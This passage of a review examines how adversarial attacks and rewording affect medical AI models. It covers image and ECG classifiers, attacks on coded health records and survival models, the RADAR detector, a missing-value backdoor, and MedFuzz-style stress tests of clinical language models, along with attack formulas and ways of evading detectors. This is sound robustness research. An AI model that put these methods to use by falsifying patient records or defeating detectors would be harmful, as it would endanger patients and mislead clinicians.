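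Image size makes attack limits hard to compare. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks need less distortion at higher resolution, which suggests that a full-size scan is harder to protect at a given ε than a 32 × 32 copy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, however, suggest that high resolution makes their mammogram models harder to attack. Both could be right if they measure distortion differently. As an image grows, a fixed Euclidean limit allows less change per pixel, while a fixed per-pixel limit allows more change in total. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail that a resistant model might have used, so the MedMNIST figures could overstate or understate the accuracy lost on full-size scans.

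More training data has a clearer effect. Han and colleagues retrained their X-ray models on 1%, 10% and 100% of the 191,027 images. With dual normalisation, more data raised the AUROC for most findings. With ordinary normalisation, the hardened model was no better at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or a collapsed lung with all the images than with a tenth of them. Hardened models were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays show it. A hospital with 100,000 scans may therefore have too few examples of a rare disease to harden a model for it. Mouton and colleagues used only MedMNIST's own training images and no pretrained weights, so a developer with more resources could probably do better at the same ε.

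The loss of accuracy also depends on the network's design. Rodriguez and colleagues compared four hardened ResNets on chest X-rays. The networks differed only in depth, but their losses in clean accuracy ranged from about 3 to 12 points.

The task may matter as much as any of these. Alhamoud and colleagues gave the same pretrained ResNet-50 the same half-and-half training at ε = 2/255 on four sets of everyday pictures as well as the tissue images. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images from the training sources ranged from 1.9 points on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches to 15.1 points on pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras. The loss on the tissue images was near the low end, at 2.2 points. Hardening a model probably sacrifices little accuracy when the classes differ in something large and plain, like the cylinder in Balli and colleagues' plastic block,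 which has a regular shape on an even background. The nine tissue types in PathMNIST differ largely in texture, and in a 32 × 32 image much of that texture may amount to a few brightness steps between neighbouring pixels. An attacker who can change every pixel by four steps can erase or imitate much of it.

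## Is the pattern the same for models of patient records and heart tracings?

We can't yet tell from experiments on patient records and heart tracings whether more accurate models flip more easily. None of the studies discussed here was designed to relate accuracy to flipping, and the one that best compares record models doesn't report their accuracy before the attack. Two others, one on survival models and one on heart tracings, do report it, but in both, whether the more accurate models flip more easily depends on the choice of patients or dataset.

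### What counts as a small change to a record

An attacker can't change a diagnosis code slightly, as they can a pixel's value, so the smallest possible attack on a coded record is to add, remove or replace one code. Researchers therefore usually limit the number of entries an attack can change.

Intensive-care records also contain measurements such as heart rate and temperature, which an attacker can shift by any amount. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on a model that predicts deaths. Suppose researchers rescale each measurement to run from 0 to 1. If heart rates in the data run from 40 to 160, a change of 0.12 is about 14 beats a minute, which few doctors would question. If temperatures run from 35 to 40 °C, the same change is 0.6 °C, enough to turn a normal reading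 into a fever.

Many entries in patient records are missing, because hospitals measure some things hourly and others once a day. Developers often fill the gaps with an average, so an attack on the completed table can alter values that nobody ever measured. Attackers can also exploit the pattern of gaps itself, which Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used as a hidden trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. Their attack also requires corrupting the training data, so it is a different threat from altering a finished model's input.

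Some changes to a patient's record would be clinically impossible or very unlikely. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) point out that type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in the coding system but almost never occur in the same patient, and that one fracture can't be both open and closed. Their attack can introduce a related code only if it often accompanies the original code in real records. A neural network must also rate the altered history as at least 0.90 similar to the original, where 1 is identical. They argue that counting changed codes is too crude a measure of how much a history has changed, because some codes are much more informative about a patient than others.

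Other attacks replace a code with another from the same diagnostic category. In one example, three such swaps lowered a patient's risk score for heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. The attack replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission, low back pain with a neck complaint, and chronic airway obstruction with a form of chronic bronchitis. Each new code looks reasonable by itself, but a careful reader might have noticed that the alcohol code changed at the second visit while the next two visits still listed alcohol abuse.

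### Attacks on coded records

An, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, built LAVA, an attack that uses a model's own attention weights and gradients to find the few codes that matter most. It lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR measures how well a model finds the sick patients without raising too many false alarms, and random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of patients who have the condition. The attack worked, but one pair of figures can't show whether better models are more resistant to it.

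Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, compared attacks on three models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. RETAIN is a recurrent network, which reads visits one after another, SAnD is a transformer, and HiTANet is designed to use the time between visits. MedAttacker has only black-box access. It removes visits and codes to measure how the score changes, learns by trial and error which positions to attack, and tries up to ten replacements from the same category for each code. It can replace at most five codes within 20 visits, which contain about 85 codes on average for heart failure.

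The table gives the share of all test patients whose correct prediction the attack flipped.

| Model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |

Random swaps flipped the prediction for fewer than 2% of patients in every case, so most of the damage comes from choosing which codes to swap. But we can't say whether the better model's predictions flipped more often, because Ye and colleagues report no accuracy or AUROC on unaltered records in either the 2021 version or the one published in 2022.

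Ye and colleagues calculated flip rates over the whole test set, including patients the models had already misclassified. A less accurate model therefore has fewer correct answers to lose, but this alone can't explain the gap between HiTANet and SAnD. Three in four patients in each dataset don't have the disease, so always answering "no disease" would be right about 75% of the time. If all three models did at least that well, their numbers of correct answers could differ by no more than a third, while the heart failure flip rates differ almost sevenfold.

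However, a model that always predicts "no disease" also never changes its prediction when a record is altered, because its output doesn't depend on the record. SAnD could look resistant for much the same reason if it rarely predicted heart failure or dementia. Its AUROC on unaltered records would show whether this is plausible.

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from transformers because fewer than 5% of SAnD's predictions flipped on two of the three tasks, but their own results make this recommendation doubtful. SAnD's predictions flipped more often than RETAIN's on kidney disease, and predictions from HiTANet, which also contains a transformer, flipped most often on all three tasks. The three models date from 2016, 2018 and 2020, so the results are limited evidence about newer transformers pretrained on large collections of records.

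The flip rates also depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Against HiTANet on heart failure, raising the limit from five swaps to 15 increased the flip rate from 23.05% to 30.52%, and allowing attacks on 40 visits instead of 20 increased it to 31.33%. Even at five swaps, the rates are only lower bounds on the share of predictions that can be flipped. LAVA, with full access to RETAIN, flipped predictions for 11.39% of dementia patients, while MedAttacker flipped 14.68% without that access, so LAVA must have missed some possible flips.

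### Models that predict how long a patient has

A survival model predicts the time until an event such as death or organ failure. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked four that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The attack could add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes. They measured performance with the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set had 3,549 patients, including 565 with observed kidney injury.

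| Model | All patients: unaltered | All patients: attacked | Injured patients only: unaltered | Injured patients only: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.549 | 0.455 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.550 | 0.413 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.064 | 0.559 | 0.481 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.060 | 0.517 | 0.393 |

The published columns for DeepHit and N-MTLR seem to have shifted by one place, and the table above corrects this. The corrected figures match the fall for N-MTLR that the researchers state in their text.

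Among all patients, the two most accurate models lost the most points. But the attack reduced every model's accuracy almost to zero, as in the 2018 image experiments, so the number of points lost mostly reflects each model's starting accuracy. Among only the patients with an observed injury, by contrast, DeepHit was the best predictor and lost the least (0.078), while N-MTLR was the worst and lost the second most (0.124). None of the models was much better than guessing on this group, however, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

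The near-total collapse also relies on information few attackers would have. The attack makes patients who stayed well look urgent and patients who developed kidney injury look safe, so the attacker has to know in advance who will develop the injury. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest an attacker might learn this from doctors' early judgments or from an accurate model used beforehand.

A bigger problem is that these changes may not be small. The attack added a diagnosis of heart attack more often than any other, in 12.4% of attacks. The researchers cite evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a model that predicts an earlier injury when that code is added is responding sensibly to a false record. A better model might well respond more strongly because it has learned this link, and it would then be rated as more vulnerable.

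### Detecting altered records

If a model is vulnerable to false records, a second program might detect them first. *RADAR* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a detector for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from 19 measurements over 48 hours. The mortality model was 89.4% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.812. About 90.5% of the patients in the data survived, so always predicting survival would have been slightly more accurate.

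RADAR uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained only on unaltered records, so it should rebuild altered ones less accurately. RADAR flags a record if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, if the model that predicts death gives the two versions different scores, or if that model is unsure about the rebuilt version. The last test contributed most to detection. RADAR then reverses the prediction for each flagged record, since there are only two possible answers.

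Wang, Tang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack meant to get past detectors of this kind. It searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

$$\max\{l_{\text{true}}(x') - l_{\text{false}}(x'),\,0\} + \alpha\lVert x'-x\rVert_p - \beta\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid x', I)$$

Here l is the model's raw score for the true or the false answer. The first term reaches zero when the prediction flips, and the second penalises large changes. The third, which is new, is the density at the original record x of a bell-shaped distribution centred on the altered record. This density depends only on the distance between the two records, so the new term is another penalty on the size of the change, although the researchers say that it makes altered records follow the same distribution as real ones.

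The results fit that reading. Adding the new term to an attack that penalises the total change reduced that total from 0.815 to 0.524, where 1 is the full range of a single measurement. However, the altered records as a group became less like real ones, with the researchers' measure of the difference rising from 0.736 to 0.811 (lower is better). When the attack instead penalised the largest single change, adding the term improved both figures.

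RADAR caught more than 90% of altered records while letting 95% of unaltered ones through. Even so, if one record in 100 were altered, a hospital that checked 10,000 records would get about 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Reversing flagged predictions didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered records, probably because many of the false alarms were cases the model had already got wrong.

RADAR's detection rate is probably too optimistic. The stronger attack keeps its changes small but doesn't use the detector, and an attacker with a copy of RADAR could search for records that pass all three of its tests. RADAR also caught larger changes more easily, and the researchers tested it with change limits of up to 1.5, well above the average total change their attacks needed to flip a prediction.

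The experiment used only one model, so it can't compare accurate and inaccurate ones. Changing a prediction from death to survival took more alteration than the reverse. Wang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of deaths in the data, which they say makes the model confident when it predicts one.

### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is a continuous signal like an image, so attackers can use PGD, but moving each point up or down by a fixed step leaves square-edged jumps that no heart produces. In a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, Han and colleagues (a different group from the one in Aachen) avoided these jumps by smoothing the change over neighbouring points. According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, their smooth attack at ε = 10 fooled a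 single network 74% of the time.

Ordinary recording noise does much less damage. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* reports that slow baseline drift lowered networks' F1 score by less than 0.04. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and its best value is 1. Patient movement and shifting electrodes lowered the score by about 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the researchers turned the tracing into an image.

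In their 2024 study of decorrelated networks, Wiedeman and Wang attacked ensembles, in which several networks average their answers. They trained some ensembles normally. In others, they penalised networks for learning similar features ("decorrelated"), gave each network a different band of frequencies ("split"), or did both. They also trained one ensemble on altered tracings. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered tracings, then under PGD, then under the smooth attack, with each attack at the smallest limit tested on that dataset.

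| Ensemble | One lead, four classes (ε = 10) | Twelve leads, nine classes (ε = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82 / 66.82 / 68.93 | 80.28 / 33.02 / 29.11 |
| Decorrelated | 84.41 / 68.23 / 68.46 | 79.66 / 28.79 / 24.88 |
| Decorrelated and split | 85.58 / 58.97 / 67.06 | 80.28 / 24.41 / 24.41 |
| Split | 86.75 / 58.97 / 63.54 | 79.81 / 23.00 / 23.47 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35 / 78.55 / 79.48 | 58.37 / 40.38 / 40.38 |

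The first four ensembles were trained only on unaltered tracings. On the single-lead data, their ranking under the smooth attack is the exact reverse of their ranking on unaltered tracings, so the most accurate ensemble's predictions flipped most often. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that accuracy and resistance conflict, but it is weak. The percentages move in steps of about 0.12 points, which implies about 850 test tracings, so the best and worst of the four differ by only about 25 correct answers before the attack. The pattern also does not appear on the twelve-lead data, where two ensembles with the same 80.28% accuracy kept 29.11% and 24.41% under the smooth attack. At ε = 50 on the single-lead data, the decorrelated ensemble kept 12.08% accuracy and the other three kept less than 4%.

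Fooling several networks at once seems harder than fooling one. Wiedeman and Wang compare the earlier 74% with a 33.18% error rate for their ordinary ensemble, but the 33.18% is for the PGD attack and includes tracings that the ensemble misclassified before the attack. The smooth attack lowered accuracy from 83.82% to 68.93%, so it flipped roughly 18% of the correct answers. The 18% and the 74% are still only loosely comparable because the networks differ.

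Adversarial training worked much better on single-lead tracings than on twelve-lead tracings. On single-lead tracings it lowered clean accuracy by half a point and raised accuracy under PGD by almost 12 points. On twelve-lead tracings it lowered clean accuracy by 22 points, more than in any of the medical image experiments described earlier, and raised accuracy under attack by about seven. The hardened ensemble therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 4% of single-lead tracings or about 75% of twelve-lead tracings. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the networks were too small to learn a resistant rule for such a complex signal, but they didn't test larger networks. The datasets also differ in the number of classes, not just the number of leads.

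Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can also signal that its answer is doubtful. Wiedeman and Wang counted an outcome as good if the ensemble was right and confident, or wrong and unsure, in which case a cardiologist could check the tracing. Under the smooth attack at ε = 50, the ensemble that was both decorrelated and split got only 3.87% of single-lead tracings right. But its outcomes were good 66.40% of the time, averaged over all possible cut-offs for "unsure", compared with 18.62% for the ordinary ensemble. On unaltered tracings, the two ensembles had similar rates of good outcomes, at 81.07% and 81.65%. The attacks aimed to make the ensemble wrong. An attacker who also tried to make its networks agree on the wrong answer might leave the cardiologist with fewer warnings.

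## Do more capable clinical language models change their answers less when the wording changes?

More accurate language models have often changed their answers less when researchers reworded a medical question, but the link is unreliable. It is strong on one set of exam questions and absent on another. In the most recent test, a small model that was almost perfect on eye-clinic notes in a familiar style did worse than two less accurate models once the notes were reworded.

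### What counts as a small change to text

Most models in this section are large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word and can answer questions about a patient. Text has no natural counterpart of ε. Ten typing errors in a note may be harmless, but changing "has chest pain" to "denies chest pain" reverses the meaning. Software that scores sentence similarity may still rate those two phrases as close.

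Researchers test sensitivity to wording by keeping the clinical facts fixed and changing the typing, spacing, tone, gender words or answer options. Hostile instructions hidden in a prompt are a different threat. Most wording experiments apply a few set changes instead of searching for the most harmful one, so their results show how ordinary variation affects models and aren't comparable with the attack success rates for images.

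*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) checked most carefully that rewording had preserved meaning. The study took 100 multiple-choice questions from DiagnosisQA and 100 from MedQA, which comes from the American medical licensing exam. A language model wrote ten versions of each question, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. A version passed only if at least two of three programs found that it and the original implied each other. After further review by two language models and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 versions remained.

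### Sixteen models on reworded exam questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 freely downloadable models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The table shows six of them. "Answers changed" is the average share of rewordings that changed a model's answer. "Questions affected" is the share of questions that a model got right in at least one wording and wrong in another.

| Model (billions of parameters) | DiagnosisQA: accuracy | DiagnosisQA: answers changed | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: answers changed | MedQA: questions affected |
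|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8) | 80% | 7% | 66% | 12% | 26% |
| Meditron 3, medical (8) | 80% | 9% | 59% | 16% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 Biomedical (8) | 77% | 9% | 72% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 73% | 11% | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| Mistral (7) | 53% | 16% | 38% | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 46% | 13% | 29% | 11% | 15% |

Across all 16 models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of answers changed is about −0.84 on DiagnosisQA, so more accurate models tended to change fewer answers. On MedQA, which was harder for the models, the correlation is about −0.04, so there was essentially no relationship.

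The last column counts only changes between right and wrong answers, so it can make weak models look more stable than they are. A model that is usually wrong can switch from one wrong option to another without affecting this measure. Across the 16 models, the measure rises with accuracy (a correlation of about 0.49). Qwen 3 Biomedical was the most accurate model on MedQA and had the most questions affected. The smallest Qwen 2.5 had the fewest, but it was among the least accurate, answering 29% of the questions correctly when guessing among five options would give 20%.

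Robust accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, gives a fairer comparison. Qwen 3 Biomedical got 72% of the original questions right and its correctness varied on 37%, so its robust accuracy must be at least 35%. The smallest Qwen's can't be more than 29%. Qwen 3 Biomedical is therefore the better choice even if every reader words the question in the least helpful way.

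These are 100-question tests, and the models ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits. Without compression, the share of MedQA questions affected rose from 18% to 25% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, almost the same as LLaMA 3.1's 26%. On DiagnosisQA, LLaMA 3.1's share fell from 20% to 12% without compression. These shifts are as large as many of the gaps between models.

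Models trained on medical text did not consistently change their answers less than their general-purpose counterparts. Rephrasing the question itself caused the most changes, and on MedQA, replacing clinical terms with lay ones caused nearly as many. A model's confidence often stayed about the same when its answer changed, so it was of little use for detecting these changes.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports smaller effects on two older models, GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. Their accuracy fell from 98–99% on the original text to 94–95% after changes to sentence structure. That is a modest fall, but the share of wrong answers rose from 1–2% to 5–6%. Both models started from nearly the same accuracy, so the result can't show whether more capable models change their answers less.

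### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's story unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. In March and April 2025 the researchers gave both versions of these 68 questions to six models of that period and asked each to reason step by step.

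| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| GPT-4o | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

The journal's table orders the models by the size of their loss, but its text lists them in a different order. The names above follow the losses given in the text, which match those in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

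In this experiment, models that were more accurate on the original questions generally lost less accuracy on the altered versions, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, and on the altered versions DeepSeek-R1 got six fewer right while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 23 fewer. The two "reasoning" models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least. That training may explain the pattern better than accuracy does, but with only two such models, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

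Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered question is also harder. A student who recognises the correct diagnosis can pick it from a list without ruling out the others, but to choose "none" she has to reject every other option. A model might also have learned that "none" is seldom the right choice in exams. So part of the drop in accuracy may reflect a harder task, even though the clinical facts are the same.

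### Adding misleading details

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) is a stricter test because it lets an attacker keep trying. GPT-4 added patient details to MedQA questions that should not change the answer but might appeal to a stereotype. After each failed attempt, it could read the target model's reasoning and confidence before trying again, up to five times. The test used 1,181 questions and seven target models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 itself.

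GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to the average human examinee (76.6%) after five attack attempts. GPT-4 had scored 90.2% on MedQA in earlier work with elaborate prompts, so the attack probably lowered its accuracy considerably, though it stayed ahead of weaker models. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, was also "surprisingly robust", so more accurate models weren't always more resistant.

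One successful attack involved a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood disorder was common, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer to that disorder. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers wrote 30 control versions with harmless details in the same places, and none affected the model as much. The other successful attacks they checked this way had p-values from 0.1 to 0.63, so ordinary extra text might have had as much effect.

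That example changed more than the wording. The additions included a sibling with an inherited blood disorder, which a doctor would want to know about even though the blood test results still point to sickle cell disease. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did change their answers, between 10% and 20% of their written explanations mentioned none of the added details, and so gave no clue to the cause.

### Patient messages

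Patients' messages are less tidy than exam questions. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med on a little over 200 cases. Some cases were posts from a medical forum, and others were machine-written summaries of cancer patients with a question attached. The researchers changed the text in nine ways, including random typing errors in 3% of characters, extra spaces, all capitals, hesitant phrasing, and what they call "colorful" language, which adds exclamations such as "wow" and words like "really".

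From each reply, the researchers extracted whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or get a test or other resource. Because the models can give different replies to the same message, the figures below show how many more changes occurred than when the researchers reran the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on visiting a clinic changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
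|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | +12.93 points | +5.42 | +5.90 |
| Hesitant language | +9.78 | +1.84 | +2.27 |
| Gender swapped | +7.82 | +1.73 | +5.07 |
| Typing errors | +7.01 | +3.14 | +1.79 |
| Extra spaces | +6.40 | +0.94 | +3.09 |
| All capitals | +5.43 | +2.08 | +2.94 |

Changing the text to all capitals disrupted advice on managing at home the least, but it still altered that advice in about five more cases per hundred. Overall accuracy on these cases stayed about the same, presumably because other answers changed from wrong to right. A hospital that compared only accuracy before and after would miss the extra patients whom the models wrongly told to stay at home.

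On a separate set of 1,333 cases from exams and dermatology, accuracy fell by around seven points. The average loss was 7.5 points when the model read an ordinary written case and 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation. The bigger difference is that the model had to give a diagnosis for these cases, but advice in response to the patient messages.

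### Were women's cases less stable?

Under most of the changes, the models changed their advice on visiting a clinic more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly dropped a recommendation that a woman see a doctor. Their advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to stay home. Counting only how often the advice changed would therefore have identified the wrong group as worse affected on that question.

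The largest gap the researchers highlight is about 7% more errors for women than for men after the researchers inserted extra spaces into messages. This result needs checking because, in an online copy of the paper, the printed example of a woman's message with extra spaces also contains the stray word "male" twice. This may be a typesetting error, but if the models saw those words, the gap would not be due to spacing.

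The researchers also asked each model to guess the patient's gender from messages without gender words, and found similar gaps between the patients it guessed were men and those it guessed were women. Removing gender words may therefore not protect women if the rest of the message still suggests that the patient is a woman. Swapping a patient's gender is a less clean test than adding typing errors, because sex can affect how likely a disease is. The researchers excluded conditions such as ovarian cancer, but some of the remaining changes in advice could still be reasonable.

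Typing errors stand in for patients with limited English or little experience of computers, and hesitant phrasing stands in for anxious patients. The results show that these writing styles affect the models' advice, but they don't show how the models treat real patients from those groups, whose messages may differ in many other ways.

### Are doctors steadier?

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared the same four model families with 36 medical students. They expanded 200 cases into 800 versions by changing gender or tone in some and turning others into machine-written conversations or summaries. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

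One study reported that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. It measured this with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the altered one. But the models almost never recommended managing the patient at home, and mutual information is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends home management in 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and reverses one answer in ten scores about 0.51 bits, and so appears more consistent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models changed their answers more often than the students.

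Conversations and summaries gave the opposite result. Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original, while the models' average advice hardly changed. Here the study counted changed answers directly, which favours models that rarely vary. It also counted ordinary disagreement between students as instability, because different students read the two versions and agreed with one another only modestly. MIT News' *LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports the researchers' view that the changes in patients' messages do not affect human clinicians' accuracy. That may be right, but this dataset can't test it because the students' answers weren't marked right or wrong.

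### Does a high exam score predict stability on patient notes?

None of these experiments measures both exam accuracy and stability on patient notes for more than a handful of models, so there is no direct answer. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Across Alkaeed and colleagues' 16 models, the share of answers that changed on DiagnosisQA correlated only weakly (about 0.14) with the share that changed on MedQA. If a model that is stable on one set of exam questions isn't reliably stable on another, its exam results are a poor guide to how it will handle the abbreviations in a nurse's hurried notes.

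*RetiJev* (October 2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be. It describes small models that grade eye disease from clinic notes written by a language model. The researchers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on notes in a single style. They then compared it with two models that had no training on the task, using the original notes, paraphrases, and paraphrases by a second language model.

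| Model | Original notes | Paraphrased | Paraphrased by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one style of note | 99.6% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Small model, also trained on paraphrases | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| General model, 27 billion parameters | 87.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 92.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |

The small model went from first to last of the three when only the wording changed, probably because it had learned the style of the notes along with the disease. A hospital that tested the model only on notes like those it was trained on would see the 99.6% and miss the drop.

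The researchers added just one paraphrase of each training case, and the model became far more stable without losing any accuracy on the original notes. Adversarial training usually makes image models less accurate on unaltered images, as the earlier sections showed, but this result suggests that a model can learn to resist ordinary rewording without a similar loss. However, the researchers did not choose the paraphrases to do the most damage, or search for a wording that would defeat the retrained model.

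## What does a cohort-level susceptibility score measure?

A cohort-level susceptibility score measures how heavily an attack relies on one measurement at one hour when it flips a model's predictions for many patients. The score is the share of patients for whom the attack alters that measurement at that hour, multiplied by the largest alteration it makes to it. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure how easily predictions flip, and a model that is harder to flip can get higher scores.

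Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the score as a way to inspect a model rather than to defeat or defend it. If a small shift in the last sodium reading would change a prediction from survival to death, hospital staff have good reason to check that reading. Attacking the records of thousands of patients shows the measurements and hours where an error might matter most.

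### The patients and the model

The data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. After cleaning, the dataset had 37,559 series of measurements, and in 4,153 of them (11.1%) the patient died in hospital. Each series covered 48 hours of six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 13 laboratory results, such as sodium and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). Each series had 912 entries, one per hour for each of the 19 measurements.

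Many of those entries were estimates, because the researchers filled each gap with the average of that patient's other readings. Half of the series covered 32 hours or less, so the researchers added filler values to the start of short series and cut the beginning off long ones. They also replaced outliers with the patient's previous value. In intensive care, an extreme result is often a true sign that the patient is dying, so this step may have removed some of the most informative readings.

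Finally, they rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.15 on this scale is fairly small. The outlier rule allows values above or below the middle half of the readings by up to 1.5 times the width of that half, so the scale spans at most four such widths. If the middle half of sodium readings ran from 136 to 142 mmol/L, a change of 0.15 would be at most 3.6 mmol/L.

The model was a small LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the hourly data in order and learns which information to keep. Its AUROC was 0.909, averaged over five rounds of training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. It correctly predicted 81% of the deaths, but 59% of the patients it predicted would die survived. These averages imply a clean accuracy of about 85%, below the 89% that a model would get by always predicting survival. The accuracy is probably lower because the researchers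 trained the model on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which makes a model more likely to predict death.

### How the attack picks a few entries

For a patient's record X, the attack looks for an altered record X̃ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde X}\; \max\big\{[Z(\tilde X)]_{y}-[Z(\tilde X)]_{\tilde y},\,-\kappa\big\}+\lambda\lVert \tilde X-X\rVert_1$$

Z gives the model's raw scores, y is the outcome it currently predicts and ỹ is the other outcome. The first term is the gap between the two outcomes' scores, which reaches zero where the prediction flips. The constant κ sets how far past that point the attack should push, and its usual value of 0 gives no reward for going further. The last term is the total size of all the changes multiplied by λ, so a larger λ penalizes changes more heavily.

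This penalty leads the attack to alter only a few entries. Suppose the score for survival exceeds the score for death by 0.6. Each unit of change in the last sodium reading closes the gap by 5, compared with 4.9 for the last glucose reading. The attack could flip the prediction by changing sodium by 0.120 or glucose by 0.122. Because the penalty is on the total change, the attack changes only sodium. If the penalty were on the squares of the changes, the attack would change each reading by about 0.06.

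Sun and colleagues also had a medical reason for wanting attacks to change few entries. An attack that alters many entries at once might create a new illness in the record, for example by adding both hypertension and heart failure for a patient who had neither.

The algorithm starts from the true record and repeats two operations until the prediction flips. It moves the entries in the direction that closes the gap, then applies a threshold that should cancel any change smaller than λ. The printed formula for the threshold is S(a) = max(a − λ, 0), applied to the whole record. Taken literally, it would subtract λ from every entry at every step. With λ = 0.01, an entry of 0.50 that doesn't affect the prediction would fall to 0.40 after ten steps.

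The formula is probably a misprint. Sun and colleagues describe cancelling small changes to the original record, which is the standard method, and their altered records leave most entries untouched, which the printed formula would not allow. The printed algorithm also takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, and so would count the penalty twice. The copy of the paper in the US National Science Foundation's repository has the same formula as the February 2018 preprint. Anyone who wants to reuse the attack should check both steps against the version of *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* published at the KDD conference later that year.

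Different values of λ give different altered records for the same patient, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing one. They picked the record with the lowest value of

$$D=\sqrt{\text{MAP}^2+2\,\text{PP}^2}$$

where MAP is the largest change to any entry and PP is the share of entries altered. Suppose one candidate alters 27 entries (3%) by up to 0.15, another alters nine entries (1%) by up to 0.30, and a third alters 91 entries (10%) by up to 0.10. Their values of D are 0.156, 0.300 and 0.173, so the first wins. The factor of 2 is there to favour altering few entries, but when the share is only 1% to 3% it hardly affects D, and the largest change decides. A different factor could pick different records and so give a different map of susceptible entries, even though the model would be the same.

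### From single patients to a cohort

Sun and colleagues use one altered record per patient to calculate three quantities for each hour i and measurement j. Δ is the change to patient k's value for measurement j at hour i, and n is the number of patients.

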